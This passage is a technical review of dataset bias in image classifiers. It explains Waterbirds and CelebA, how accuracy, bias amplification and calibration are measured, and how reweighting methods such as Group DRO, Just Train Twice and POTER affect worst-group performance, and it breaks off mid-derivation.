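# Reweighting and oversampling against dataset bias in image classifiers: effects on accuracy, calibration and bias

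## What dataset bias is, and how accuracy, bias and calibration are measured

Dataset bias is a mismatch between the images used to train a classifier and the images it is later used on. An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from labelled examples and can come to rely on anything in them that predicts the label. If nearly every gull in the training set is photographed against the sea, a sea background predicts the label "gull" about as well as the bird itself does. Such a link between a class and an attribute that does not define it is called a spurious correlation, and it may not hold when the classifier is used.

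In this literature, a group is the set of images that share a class label and a value of the second attribute, such as gulls photographed over land. A minority group has few training images, usually because its images go against the spurious correlation. Classifiers trained in the standard way tend to perform poorly on minority groups. The common remedies give these groups more influence during training, which changes the model's accuracy, its bias and the reliability of its confidence scores at the same time. Each of these three is defined in several ways, and two of the definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

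### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most experiments on the subject use two datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, ducks and pelicans, from landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class are on the matching background and 5% are on the other one.

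CelebA is a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Sagawa and colleagues use it for the task of predicting whether the person has blond hair, with gender as the second attribute. Blond men are rare in the collection, a skew that nobody engineered. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) gives the counts for every group.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share | Test images | Share |
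|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 11.1% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 11.1% |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 | 48.9% |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 | 37.7% |
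| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 | 12.4% |
| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 | 0.9% |

Waterbirds' test set has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds within each class, so half of its images belong to groups that make up 5% of the training set. Luo and colleagues call it "approximately group-balanced", though landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by 3.5 to 1. CelebA keeps its official split, and its test set is much like its training set. Sagawa and colleagues could balance Waterbirds because they made the images themselves, but they could not make more photographs of blond celebrities for CelebA in the same way. They also balanced Waterbirds' validation set (the images used for choosing training settings), and they warn that tuning for the rare groups would be harder and noisier on a skewed one.

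The correlation also differs in strength. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured it with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and found 0.87 for Waterbirds and 0.31 for CelebA. In Waterbirds, guessing the kind of bird from the background alone is right for 95% of the training images. In CelebA, most women, like most men, are not blond, so guessing that every woman is blond and every man is not would be right less often than answering "not blond" every time. Gender can only change the answer in CelebA when the hair colour is unclear.

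### Empirical risk minimisation and the shortcut

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training images, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\bar{\ell}_g(\theta)$$

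The second form groups the terms of the same sum, with $n_g$ the number of images in group $g$ and $\bar{\ell}_g$ their average loss. Each group counts in proportion to its size. Waterbirds on land have 1.2% of the total weight, so misclassifying all of them adds little to a model's overall loss.

Using the background is, moreover, the correct thing to do on the training distribution. Yang and colleagues show this by splitting an image $x$ into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which belong to the class itself, and an attribute $a$, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives

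$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

The middle factor represents the spurious correlation. If the attribute is more common in class $y$ than outside it, the factor exceeds one and raises the probability of $y$, whatever the core features look like. In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have a water background. If the background is unrelated to the bird's looks within each class, a water background multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 19, and a land background divides them by 19. Suppose a bird's shape and plumage put the odds at ten to one for a waterbird, a probability of 91%. A forest background lowers that probability to 34%, and the model predicts "landbird". In CelebA, a male face divides the odds of "blond" by about 8.4. On a test set where background and class are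 unrelated, the correct factor is one, so a model that still applies 19 misclassifies some birds whose shape and plumage indicate the right class.

That account is incomplete for large networks, because they can fit every training image. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, by ERM until it classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly even in the worst group. Its test accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group; on CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Most likely, the network learned the shortcut for most of the data and memorised the exceptions, which did not help it classify new ones. When the researchers added a strong penalty on large parameters to prevent the network from memorising everything, ERM did poorly on the rare groups even in training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 35.7% on training images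 and 21.3% on test images.

*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) shows more cleanly that the shortcut does harm. The study used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and converted some of them to greyscale so that five classes were 95% colour and the other five were 95% greyscale. A network trained on this mixture classified 89.0% of colour test images correctly, while a network trained only on greyscale images classified 93.0% of the same images correctly. The first network did worse, even though its training images contained strictly more information, because it had associated colour with five of the classes.

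More recent papers still report this failure. Luo and colleagues (2026) report ERM worst-group accuracies of 73.2% on Waterbirds and 44.6% on CelebA. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes ERM models with nearly perfect accuracy on the majority groups and nearly zero on the minority groups, often even though the models classified every minority training image correctly. *SpurLens* (2025) reports significant accuracy gaps on Waterbirds for every multimodal language model tested, although none had been trained on the dataset. However, the dataset's composite images may confuse such models for other reasons.

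### Measures of accuracy

Let $\text{acc}_g$ be the share of test images in group $g$ that the model classifies correctly, $m_g$ the number of test images in that group, $m$ their total and $G$ the number of groups. Then

$$\text{average}=\sum_g\frac{m_g}{m}\,\text{acc}_g,\qquad \text{adjusted}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_g\text{acc}_g,\qquad \text{worst-group}=\min_g\,\text{acc}_g$$

Average accuracy is the only one of these measures that depends on the make-up of the test set, and on Waterbirds it is calculated in two ways. Yang and colleagues define it as accuracy over all test images, as above. Sagawa and colleagues replace the test proportions $m_g/m$ with the training proportions, to estimate how the model would do on data as skewed as the training data. A model with 99% accuracy on the two common groups and 70% on the two rare ones averages 97.6% with training weights and 84.5% with test weights.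 This difference probably explains why the 2026 ERM model of Luo and colleagues has a lower average on Waterbirds (90.8%) than the 2019 one (97.3%), although it does better in the worst group. Averages from different papers can be compared only after checking which weights they use.

Worst-group accuracy has a different weakness, which is sampling noise. CelebA's test set contains 180 blond men, so one image changes the accuracy for this group by more than half a point. At 41% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points in each direction. Differences of two or three points between methods on this group mean little unless they hold up over repeated training runs, and even repeated runs do not remove the uncertainty from testing on only 180 photographs.

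None of the three shows what a positive answer is worth. Precision does: of the images the model assigns to a class $c$, it is the share that really belong there. Worst-class precision takes the lowest value over the classes,

$$\min_c\frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FP_c}$$

with $TP_c$ the true positives and $FP_c$ the false positives for class $c$. The measure is sensitive to class sizes. CelebA's test set has 2,660 blond people and 17,302 others. A model that finds every blond person but also calls 5% of the others blond has a worst-group accuracy of at least 90% if its false alarms are spread evenly. It also produces 865 false alarms, and its precision for "blond" is 75%.

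### Measures of bias

A bias score is any number that measures unequal treatment of groups. Error-rate gaps are the most direct. With two attribute values, 0 and 1, and a positive class $y=1$, they are

$$\Delta_{TPR}=\left|P(\hat{y}=1\mid y=1,a=0)-P(\hat{y}=1\mid y=1,a=1)\right|$$

$$\Delta_{FPR}=\left|P(\hat{y}=1\mid y=0,a=0)-P(\hat{y}=1\mid y=0,a=1)\right|$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction. On CelebA the true-positive gap compares the share of blond women the model recognises with the share of blond men. The false-positive gap compares how often it wrongly calls women and men blond. Some papers report the plain accuracy gap between women and men instead, which can hide a lot. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, imagine a classifier for the activity "painting" that is always right about men, on data where 75% of the women are painting. If it predicts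 painting for too many women or for too few, the accuracy gap comes out the same, although the first error strengthens the stereotype in the data and the second weakens it.

Bias amplification is meant to tell these cases apart. It compares the skew in a model's predictions with the skew already in the data. Wang and colleagues use a version, adapted from a 2017 metric by Zhao and colleagues, that for an attribute more common among women reads

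$$BA=\frac{P_w}{P_m+P_w}-\frac{N_w}{N_m+N_w}$$

Here $P_w$ and $P_m$ are the numbers of women and men whom the model labels positive, and $N_w$ and $N_m$ are the numbers who really are. For attributes more common among men, $P_m$ and $N_m$ go in the numerators. A positive score means that the model exaggerates the association, zero that it reproduces it, and a negative score that its predictions are more even between the sexes than reality. Their ERM baseline scored 0.010, averaged over 34 CelebA attributes. For the colour-and-grey images, where the test set is balanced and the right share is one half, they average over the classes $C$:

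$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{\max(\text{Gr}_c,\text{Col}_c)}{\text{Gr}_c+\text{Col}_c}-0.5$$

with $\text{Gr}_c$ and $\text{Col}_c$ the numbers of grey and colour test images that the model assigns to class $c$. ERM scored 0.074 on this one.

Zero amplification is a modest standard because, as *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out, it requires only that a model be no more skewed than its training data. Negative scores are also easy to misread as success, since mistakes alone can produce them. Of the 2,660 blond people in CelebA's test set, 93.2% are women. If a model recognised all of them but also labelled 300 dark-haired men as blond, women would make up 83.8% of its positive predictions, and its bias amplification would be −0.094.

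The score also depends strongly on the decision threshold, the confidence above which a model assigns a label. Wang and Russakovsky reexamined the 2017 results on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, where the model had labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true share was 71.2%. Adjusting the threshold until the two rates matched cut the measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, while the original paper's method for reducing amplification cut it only to 0.021. They add that random seeds, the arbitrary starting values of a training run, affect fairness scores more than accuracy.

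Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, observe that several bias amplification metrics return zero whenever class and attribute are balanced in the training set, because there is no correlation between the two to amplify. A zero on such a training set is almost no evidence of fairness, since bias can survive the balancing. In their example, half of the cooking pictures show women, but the women tend to wear hairnets, which are not annotated, and the model associates hairnets with both women and cooking. *DPA* instead trains a small auxiliary model to predict the class from the attribute, once with the true labels and once with the classifier's predictions, and compares how well it does in each case. A second score is based on predicting the attribute from the class.

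### Calibration and its usual estimate

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it picks. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. A calibrated classifier is not necessarily accurate. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a dataset that is half dogs and half cats, where a model that answers 50% for every picture is calibrated but useless for telling them apart.

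The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. As *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sets it out, one sorts the predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence and takes a weighted average of the gap in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{|B_k|}{m}\left|\text{acc}(B_k)-\text{conf}(B_k)\right|$$

Here $|B_k|$ is the number of predictions in bin $k$, $\text{acc}(B_k)$ their accuracy and $\text{conf}(B_k)$ their mean confidence. Fifteen bins is the usual choice.

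Binning can make the estimate too low or too high. Within a bin, overconfidence on some images cancels underconfidence on others, which lowers the estimate. Kumar and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the binned error never exceeds the true error. For a network on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, they measured an error of about 2 points with 15 bins, when the true error was at least twice that. With few images, the estimate tends to be too high, because the accuracy in a sparsely filled bin differs from its true value by chance, and taking the absolute value counts deviations in either direction as error. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model on samples of 200 images and got a 15-bin ECE well above zero. They recommend bins that hold equal numbers of images, and estimators that correct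 for this chance error.

The upward distortion is largest for minority groups, so it can be mistaken for unfairness toward them. If CelebA's 180 blond men are spread over about eight bins between 50% and 100% confidence, each bin holds about 22 images. At an accuracy of 80%, chance alone shifts the measured accuracy of such a bin by about 7 points on average. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) reports a model that seemed better calibrated for light-skinned than for dark-skinned patients until the researchers accounted for the different group sizes. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) finds the same problem in medical prediction models and offers corrections that reduce the estimate's accuracy only slightly. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measures the effect within a single text dataset, where the mean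 ECE was 26.3 points in samples of 50 sentences and 24.0 in samples of 500.

### One model under every measure

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images in four groups: 480 waterbirds on water, 20 waterbirds on land, 20 landbirds on water and 480 landbirds on land. The model classifies 98% of the images correctly in each large group and 60% in each small one, and it gives every answer a confidence of 96.5%. The table gives the model's scores on these images and on another 1,000 with 250 in each group, where its confidence and its accuracy within each group are the same. Bias amplification here compares the share of predicted waterbirds that have water backgrounds with the share of actual waterbirds that do.

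| Measure | 480 / 20 / 20 / 480 | 250 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 96.5% | 79.0% |
| Adjusted accuracy | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Worst-class precision | 96.5% | 79.0% |
| True-positive and false-positive gaps | 38 points each | 38 points each |
| Bias amplification | −0.003 | +0.19 |
| ECE | 0.0 points | 17.5 points |

On the skewed test set, the model appears nearly flawless on four of these measures. Its bias amplification is slightly negative because it misclassifies 8 of the 20 landbirds on water as waterbirds, which strengthens the association, but also about 10 of the 480 landbirds on land, which weakens it. But the true-positive gap on the same images is 38 points.

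The ECE of zero results from the same kind of cancellation. All predictions fall into one bin, where mean confidence and mean accuracy are both 96.5%. The model is underconfident by 1.5 points on the 960 majority images and overconfident by 36.5 points on the 40 minority images. Weighted by group size, these errors cancel almost exactly. Using more bins would not separate them, because every prediction has the same confidence. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes the general problem that a model can look well calibrated at every level of confidence and still be badly miscalibrated on particular kinds of input. With the even split, the errors no longer balance, and the ECE rises to 17.5 points even though the model is unchanged. An ECE measured on Waterbirds' test set, where half the images belong to minority groups, is therefore not directly comparable to one measured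 on CelebA's.

Computing the calibration error separately for each group reveals the 36.5-point overconfidence, but the estimate is imprecise. With 20 images in a group, an observed accuracy of 60% has a standard error of 11 points, so the overconfidence could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 58 points.

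## Reweighting the training loss

Blond men supply 0.9% of the terms in an ERM average over CelebA, so a model can misclassify them at little cost. Reweighting raises that cost. It multiplies the loss of each image $i$ by a weight that depends on the image's group $g_i$:

$$\hat{\theta}_{w}=\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_{g_i}\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{g}\frac{w_g n_g}{n}\,\bar{\ell}_g(\theta)$$

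If the weights average one over the training set, group $g$ counts as though it made up a share $w_g n_g/n$ of the data. Sagawa and colleagues give the general rule that minimising a weighted loss over data from a distribution $P$ is the same as minimising the unweighted loss over a distribution $Q$ with $Q(z)\propto w(z)P(z)$, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing $Q$. Drawing rare images more often during training aims at the same $Q$. The weights cannot add variety, however, because the training set still contains the same 1,387 photographs of blond men, whatever their share of the loss.

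### Two weightings of CelebA

The commonest choice is inverse group frequency, which gives each of the $G$ groups the same total weight:

$$w_g=\frac{n}{G\,n_g}$$

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses the version without $G$, which gives each blond man in CelebA a weight of 117.4. Dividing by $G = 4$, the number of groups, reduces this to 29.3 and makes the average weight one. The constant only rescales the training steps.

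Kamiran and Calders proposed a different formula for tables of records. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, set it out as the share a group would have if attribute and class were independent, divided by the share it actually has:

$$w_{a,y}=\frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}$$

For blond men, the numerator is the share of men (41.9%) times the share of blond people (14.9%), or 6.3%. Dividing by the actual share of blond men, 0.85%, gives a weight of about 7.3.

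| Group | Images | Share | Inverse-frequency weight | New share | Kamiran–Calders weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 0.57 | 25% | 1.12 | 49.4% |
| non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 0.61 | 25% | 0.87 | 35.7% |
| blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 1.78 | 25% | 0.62 | 8.7% |
| blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 29.3 | 25% | 7.34 | 6.3% |

Both weightings remove the correlation between sex and blond hair. In the raw data, 24.2% of women and 2.0% of men are blond. Kamiran–Calders weights make the share 14.9% for both sexes, which is the share of blond people in the whole collection. Inverse-frequency weights make it 50% for both, so the model trains as if half of all people were blond.

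The difference comes from how many times more weight each method gives a blond man than a non-blond man. With Kamiran and Calders' formula, this ratio is 8.4, exactly the factor by which a male face lowers the odds of "blond" in the raw data, so the weights cancel the shortcut and leave the class shares unchanged. With inverse frequency, the ratio is 48, which is 8.4 multiplied by 5.7, the number of non-blond people for every blond one. The extra factor of 5.7 shifts the model's predicted probabilities towards "blond" for both women and men.

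Large weights also make training noisier, because a few images account for much of the loss. A standard measure of this effect is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, which is the number of equally weighted images whose average would be about as noisy as the weighted average. For CelebA's 162,770 images, it is about 118,000 with Kamiran–Calders weights and about 20,000 with inverse-frequency weights.

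Neither target distribution matches the collected data, and reweighting toward either one can worsen performance on data like those collected. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for regression models trained by ERM, that relying less on a spurious feature can raise the loss on test data with the same correlation as the training data.

### Group DRO

Fixed weights equalise the influence of the groups, but some groups may still be harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, works on the results instead. It looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest possible loss:

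$$\min_{\theta}\max_{g}\bar{\ell}_g(\theta)=\min_{\theta}\max_{q}\sum_{g}q_g\,\bar{\ell}_g(\theta)$$

Here $q$ is a set of non-negative group weights that add up to one. The two sides are equal because the weights that make the sum largest put everything on the worst group. Always training on only the worst group would make the process jump from one group to another, and Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of that kind unstable. Their own algorithm moves the weights gradually:

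1. Give every group the same weight, $q_g=1/G$.
2. Draw training images and compute the loss of each group under the current model.
3. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\bar{\ell}_g)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Update the model with an ordinary gradient step on the loss weighted by $q$, then return to step 2.

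Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$q_g^{(t)}=\frac{q_g^{(t-1)}\exp\!\left(\eta\,\bar{\ell}_g^{(t-1)}\right)}{\sum_{h}q_h^{(t-1)}\exp\!\left(\eta\,\bar{\ell}_h^{(t-1)}\right)}$$

Suppose the losses on CelebA stayed at 0.1 for both non-blond groups, 0.4 for blond women and 2.0 for blond men over 100 updates with $\eta=0.01$. The group weights would move from 25% each to 10%, 10%, 13% and 67%. On the scale of the table above, each image of a blond man would then have a weight of 78, well over twice its inverse-frequency weight. In real training, the loss on blond men falls as their weight rises. Because every update multiplies the old weight, the current weights reflect the sum of all past losses. The weights stop changing once the groups have equal losses, but they do not return to 25% each.

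Group DRO's extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time. For convex problems, where every local minimum is a global one, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. For these problems, some set of fixed weights would give the same solution, but finding those weights means solving the Group DRO problem itself. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so suitable fixed weights may not exist. They construct an example with two data points in which Group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting ends at 1.0.

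They implemented fixed inverse-frequency weighting as balanced sampling. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for fixed weighting and 91.4% for Group DRO. On CelebA it was 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Both methods' gains over ERM are far outside the margin of error, but Group DRO's lead over fixed weighting is only about two standard errors on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA. The difference between the two methods was clearest on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where fixed weighting scored 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, and Group DRO scored 77.7%.

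A network overfits small groups more easily, so groups with equal training losses can have different test losses. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before comparing the groups, where $C$ is a constant to be tuned. At $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C=4$, the small groups did better and the large ones did worse.

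### Weights without group labels

All of these formulas require a group label for each training image. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* calls this requirement a main obstacle in practice, because labelling by hand is often infeasible. Rough labels can be enough. Sagawa and colleagues trained Group DRO on CelebA with lipstick labels in place of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using gender and 37.8% for ERM.

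Without any attribute, the usual substitute is the model's own mistakes. Just Train Twice, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues introduced in 2021, first trains an ordinary ERM model and collects the set $E$ of training images it misclassifies. It then trains a second model from scratch, counting those images $\lambda$ times:

$$\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

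The method assumes that a model relying on the background will misclassify waterbirds on land. The first model has to be a poor one, because a network trained until it fits every image leaves $E$ empty. A short first run makes $E$ too large, as the 2019 ERM models illustrate. After one pass through Waterbirds, the model still misclassified 13.8% of training images, or about 660, of which at most 240 can belong to the two minority groups. On CelebA, about 14,000 images were misclassified, and fewer than one in ten of them can show blond men. The extra weight therefore goes largely to misclassified images outside the minority groups.

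Learning from Failure, by Nam and colleagues (2020), avoids the two separate stages by training two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that makes it more biased, the generalised cross-entropy $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. Its gradient equals the ordinary one multiplied by $p^q$. With $q=0.7$, an image at $p=0.9$ keeps 93% of its usual pull and an image at $p=0.1$ keeps 20%. Images that fit the shortcut are easy from early on, so this network keeps learning from them and largely ignores the exceptions. The second network trains on the ordinary loss with the weight

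$$w_i=\frac{\ell_i^{\text{biased}}}{\ell_i^{\text{biased}}+\ell_i^{\text{second}}}$$

If the biased network gives a waterbird on land a 5% probability of being a waterbird and the second network gives it 50%, the losses are 3.0 and 0.69, and the weight is 0.81. For a waterbird on water with probabilities of 99% and 90%, the weight is 0.09. Unlike the error set of Just Train Twice, these weights change throughout training and can take any value between zero and one.

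Both methods treat a high loss as a sign of a minority image, but a mislabelled image also has a high loss. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, propose POTER, which does not use the loss. It compares training images with a small reference set of validation images whose groups are known, and most or all of these images come from minority groups. A network pretrained on other photographs turns every image into a list of features. POTER then solves an optimal transport problem, finding the way to move the training distribution onto the reference distribution that minimises the average squared distance between the features of matched images. Images can only be matched within their own class, because otherwise a landbird on water could match a waterbird on water through their shared background.

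The solution assigns each training image a number $f_i$, which tells how fast the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. Images unlike the reference set have a high $f_i$. The weights are then

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-f_j/\tau)}$$

A small $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the images closest to the reference set, and a large one makes the weights nearly equal. The classifier is then trained once by weighted ERM. On Waterbirds, with the weights scaled to average one, the mean weights were 0.31 for landbirds on land, 6.32 for landbirds on water, 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 1.87 for waterbirds on water. Inverse group frequency would give 0.34, 6.5, 21.4 and 1.1, in the same order. The method recovers much of the group weighting without group labels for the training images, and it also gives different weights to images within a group. The middle half of the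 weights for waterbirds on land runs from 0.91 to 16.07, and a waterbird on water with some land in the picture has a larger weight than one on open water.

The comparison by Jo and colleagues gives these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| POTER | validation | 90.9% | 90.4% |
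| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.6% | 89.3% |

POTER and Group DRO are effectively tied, because testing on 180 blond men gives a standard error of over two points. But when 30% of the training labels were flipped at random, Group DRO fell to 52.2% on Waterbirds and 54.8% on CelebA, while POTER scored 85.3% and 78.2%. Labeling a picture of a landbird on land as a waterbird raises the loss, which Group DRO responds to, but it does not make the picture resemble a waterbird on land.

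Calling the validation labels "limited" can be misleading for Waterbirds, whose validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land and 466 landbirds on water, compared with 56 and 184 in the training set. A method that uses the validation labels therefore has more labelled minority images than one restricted to the training set. CelebA is a more realistic test, with 182 blond men in the validation set and 1,387 in the training set. How the method would perform if a group were missing from the validation set is an open problem.

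### Weights for a continuous attribute

Some attributes, such as skin tone, have no natural groups. Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, object to sorting skin into six types because tone also varies within a type. In their data, a ResNet-50's estimated accuracy fell by about 20% from the more common to the rarer tones within the largest category, the lightest skin, and giving that whole category a single weight cannot correct this.

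They worked with HAM10000, a collection of photographs of skin lesions in seven diagnostic classes. After masking out hair and the lesion itself, they computed the tone of each remaining pixel from its lightness $L^*$ and its blue–yellow value $b^*$, as the angle $\arctan((L^*-50)/b^*)$ in degrees. Each image then has a distribution of tones, and its distance $d$ from the typical distribution measures how unusual the skin is. A smoothed histogram of these distances estimates the density $\hat{f}(d)$, and the weight is

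$$w(d)=1-\frac{\hat{f}(d)-\min\hat{f}}{\max\hat{f}-\min\hat{f}}$$

These weights lie between zero and one, whereas inverse-frequency weights have no upper limit. The rarest images get a weight of one, and an image at the peak of the density gets a weight of zero, so it doesn't contribute to the loss. The weights also depend on the distance measure, and the study tested eleven measures on three networks.

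To judge the result, the researchers divided the images into bins by distance and correlated the number of training images in each bin with test accuracy. A correlation of zero means that accuracy does not depend on how common a skin tone is. The correlation for ResNet-50 went from −0.434 to −0.002 with the Wasserstein distance, but the correlation for a vision transformer rose from 0.812 to 0.947 with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Across all 33 combinations of network and distance, the correlation moved closer to zero in 14 (seven of them with ResNet-50), stayed the same in one and moved further away in 18, although the abstract reports "superior performance" for the method.

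Very dark skin is almost absent from the evaluation, which includes 12 images of type 5 and 4 of type 6. Ordinary reweighting by skin type raised ResNet-50's accuracy on type 6 from 25% to 75%, a difference of two images. It lowered a smaller network's accuracy on type 6 from 50% to 25%, a difference of one image. The density formula is a reasonable way to extend weights to continuous attributes, but this study does not establish that it reduces bias.

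### Why weights fade in large networks

Kamiran and Calders designed their weights for methods that count frequencies, where doubling a record's weight has the same effect as entering it twice. In a neural network trained for long enough, the weights can lose almost all their effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, using 5,000 images of each and class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the networks favoured the class with the larger weight. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images they classified as dogs no longer followed the weights. The 17 differently weighted models agreed on 82% of test images on average, while models that differed only in their random starting values agreed on 78%. Because the data were balanced and had no planted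 shortcut, the experiment shows this fading in isolation but did not test how weighting affects minority groups.

The cause lies in the shape of the usual loss. Let $m$ be the margin, the amount by which the model's score for the correct class exceeds its score for the other one. Once the model classifies an image correctly with a large margin, its cross-entropy loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight changes it to

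$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 29.3 therefore acts like a margin shortfall of $\ln 29.3\approx 3.4$. If typical margins are around 2, that image needs a much larger margin than the others to reach the same loss. But a network that already classifies every training image correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, which makes the margins grow. At margins of 100, a shortfall of 3.4 hardly matters. For linear models, the end point is known exactly: it is the max-margin classifier, whose smallest margin is as large as possible relative to the size of its parameters. This classifier depends only on where the training images lie. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gave a formal account of how the effect of the weights fades and extended it to weights that the model learns as it trains.

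Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2020 that the common end point is a poor one when the data contain a strong shortcut, so the fading does harm. They trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, all with inverse-frequency weights. The narrowest network could not fit the training data, and its worst-group error was 12.4% in training and 25.6% on the test set. The wide networks made no training errors and had a lower average error, but their worst-group test error was above 60%. On Waterbirds, with a simpler type of model, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for models too small to fit the data and 42.4% for models that fitted them perfectly.

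Their explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise few images. A model that uses the background must memorise the exceptions, of which Waterbirds has 240. A model that uses the bird must memorise the images in which the bird is hard to make out, which would be 480 images if this were true of one in ten. Using the background then requires less memorisation, and reweighting does not change this, because a waterbird on land is still one image to memorise whether its weight is 1 or 21. In simulations, large models stopped doing worse than small ones when the groups were equal in size or when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, which fits the explanation. For a simplified linear model with an extreme imbalance, they prove that the worst-group error is at least two thirds when the model is large enough, and under a quarter when the model has no capacity to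 memorise.

Group DRO changes its weights during training, which might seem to offer a way out. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that for some models it does not. The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than images, where each training step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{(t)}\,x_i\left(f^{(t)}(x_i)-y_i\right)$$

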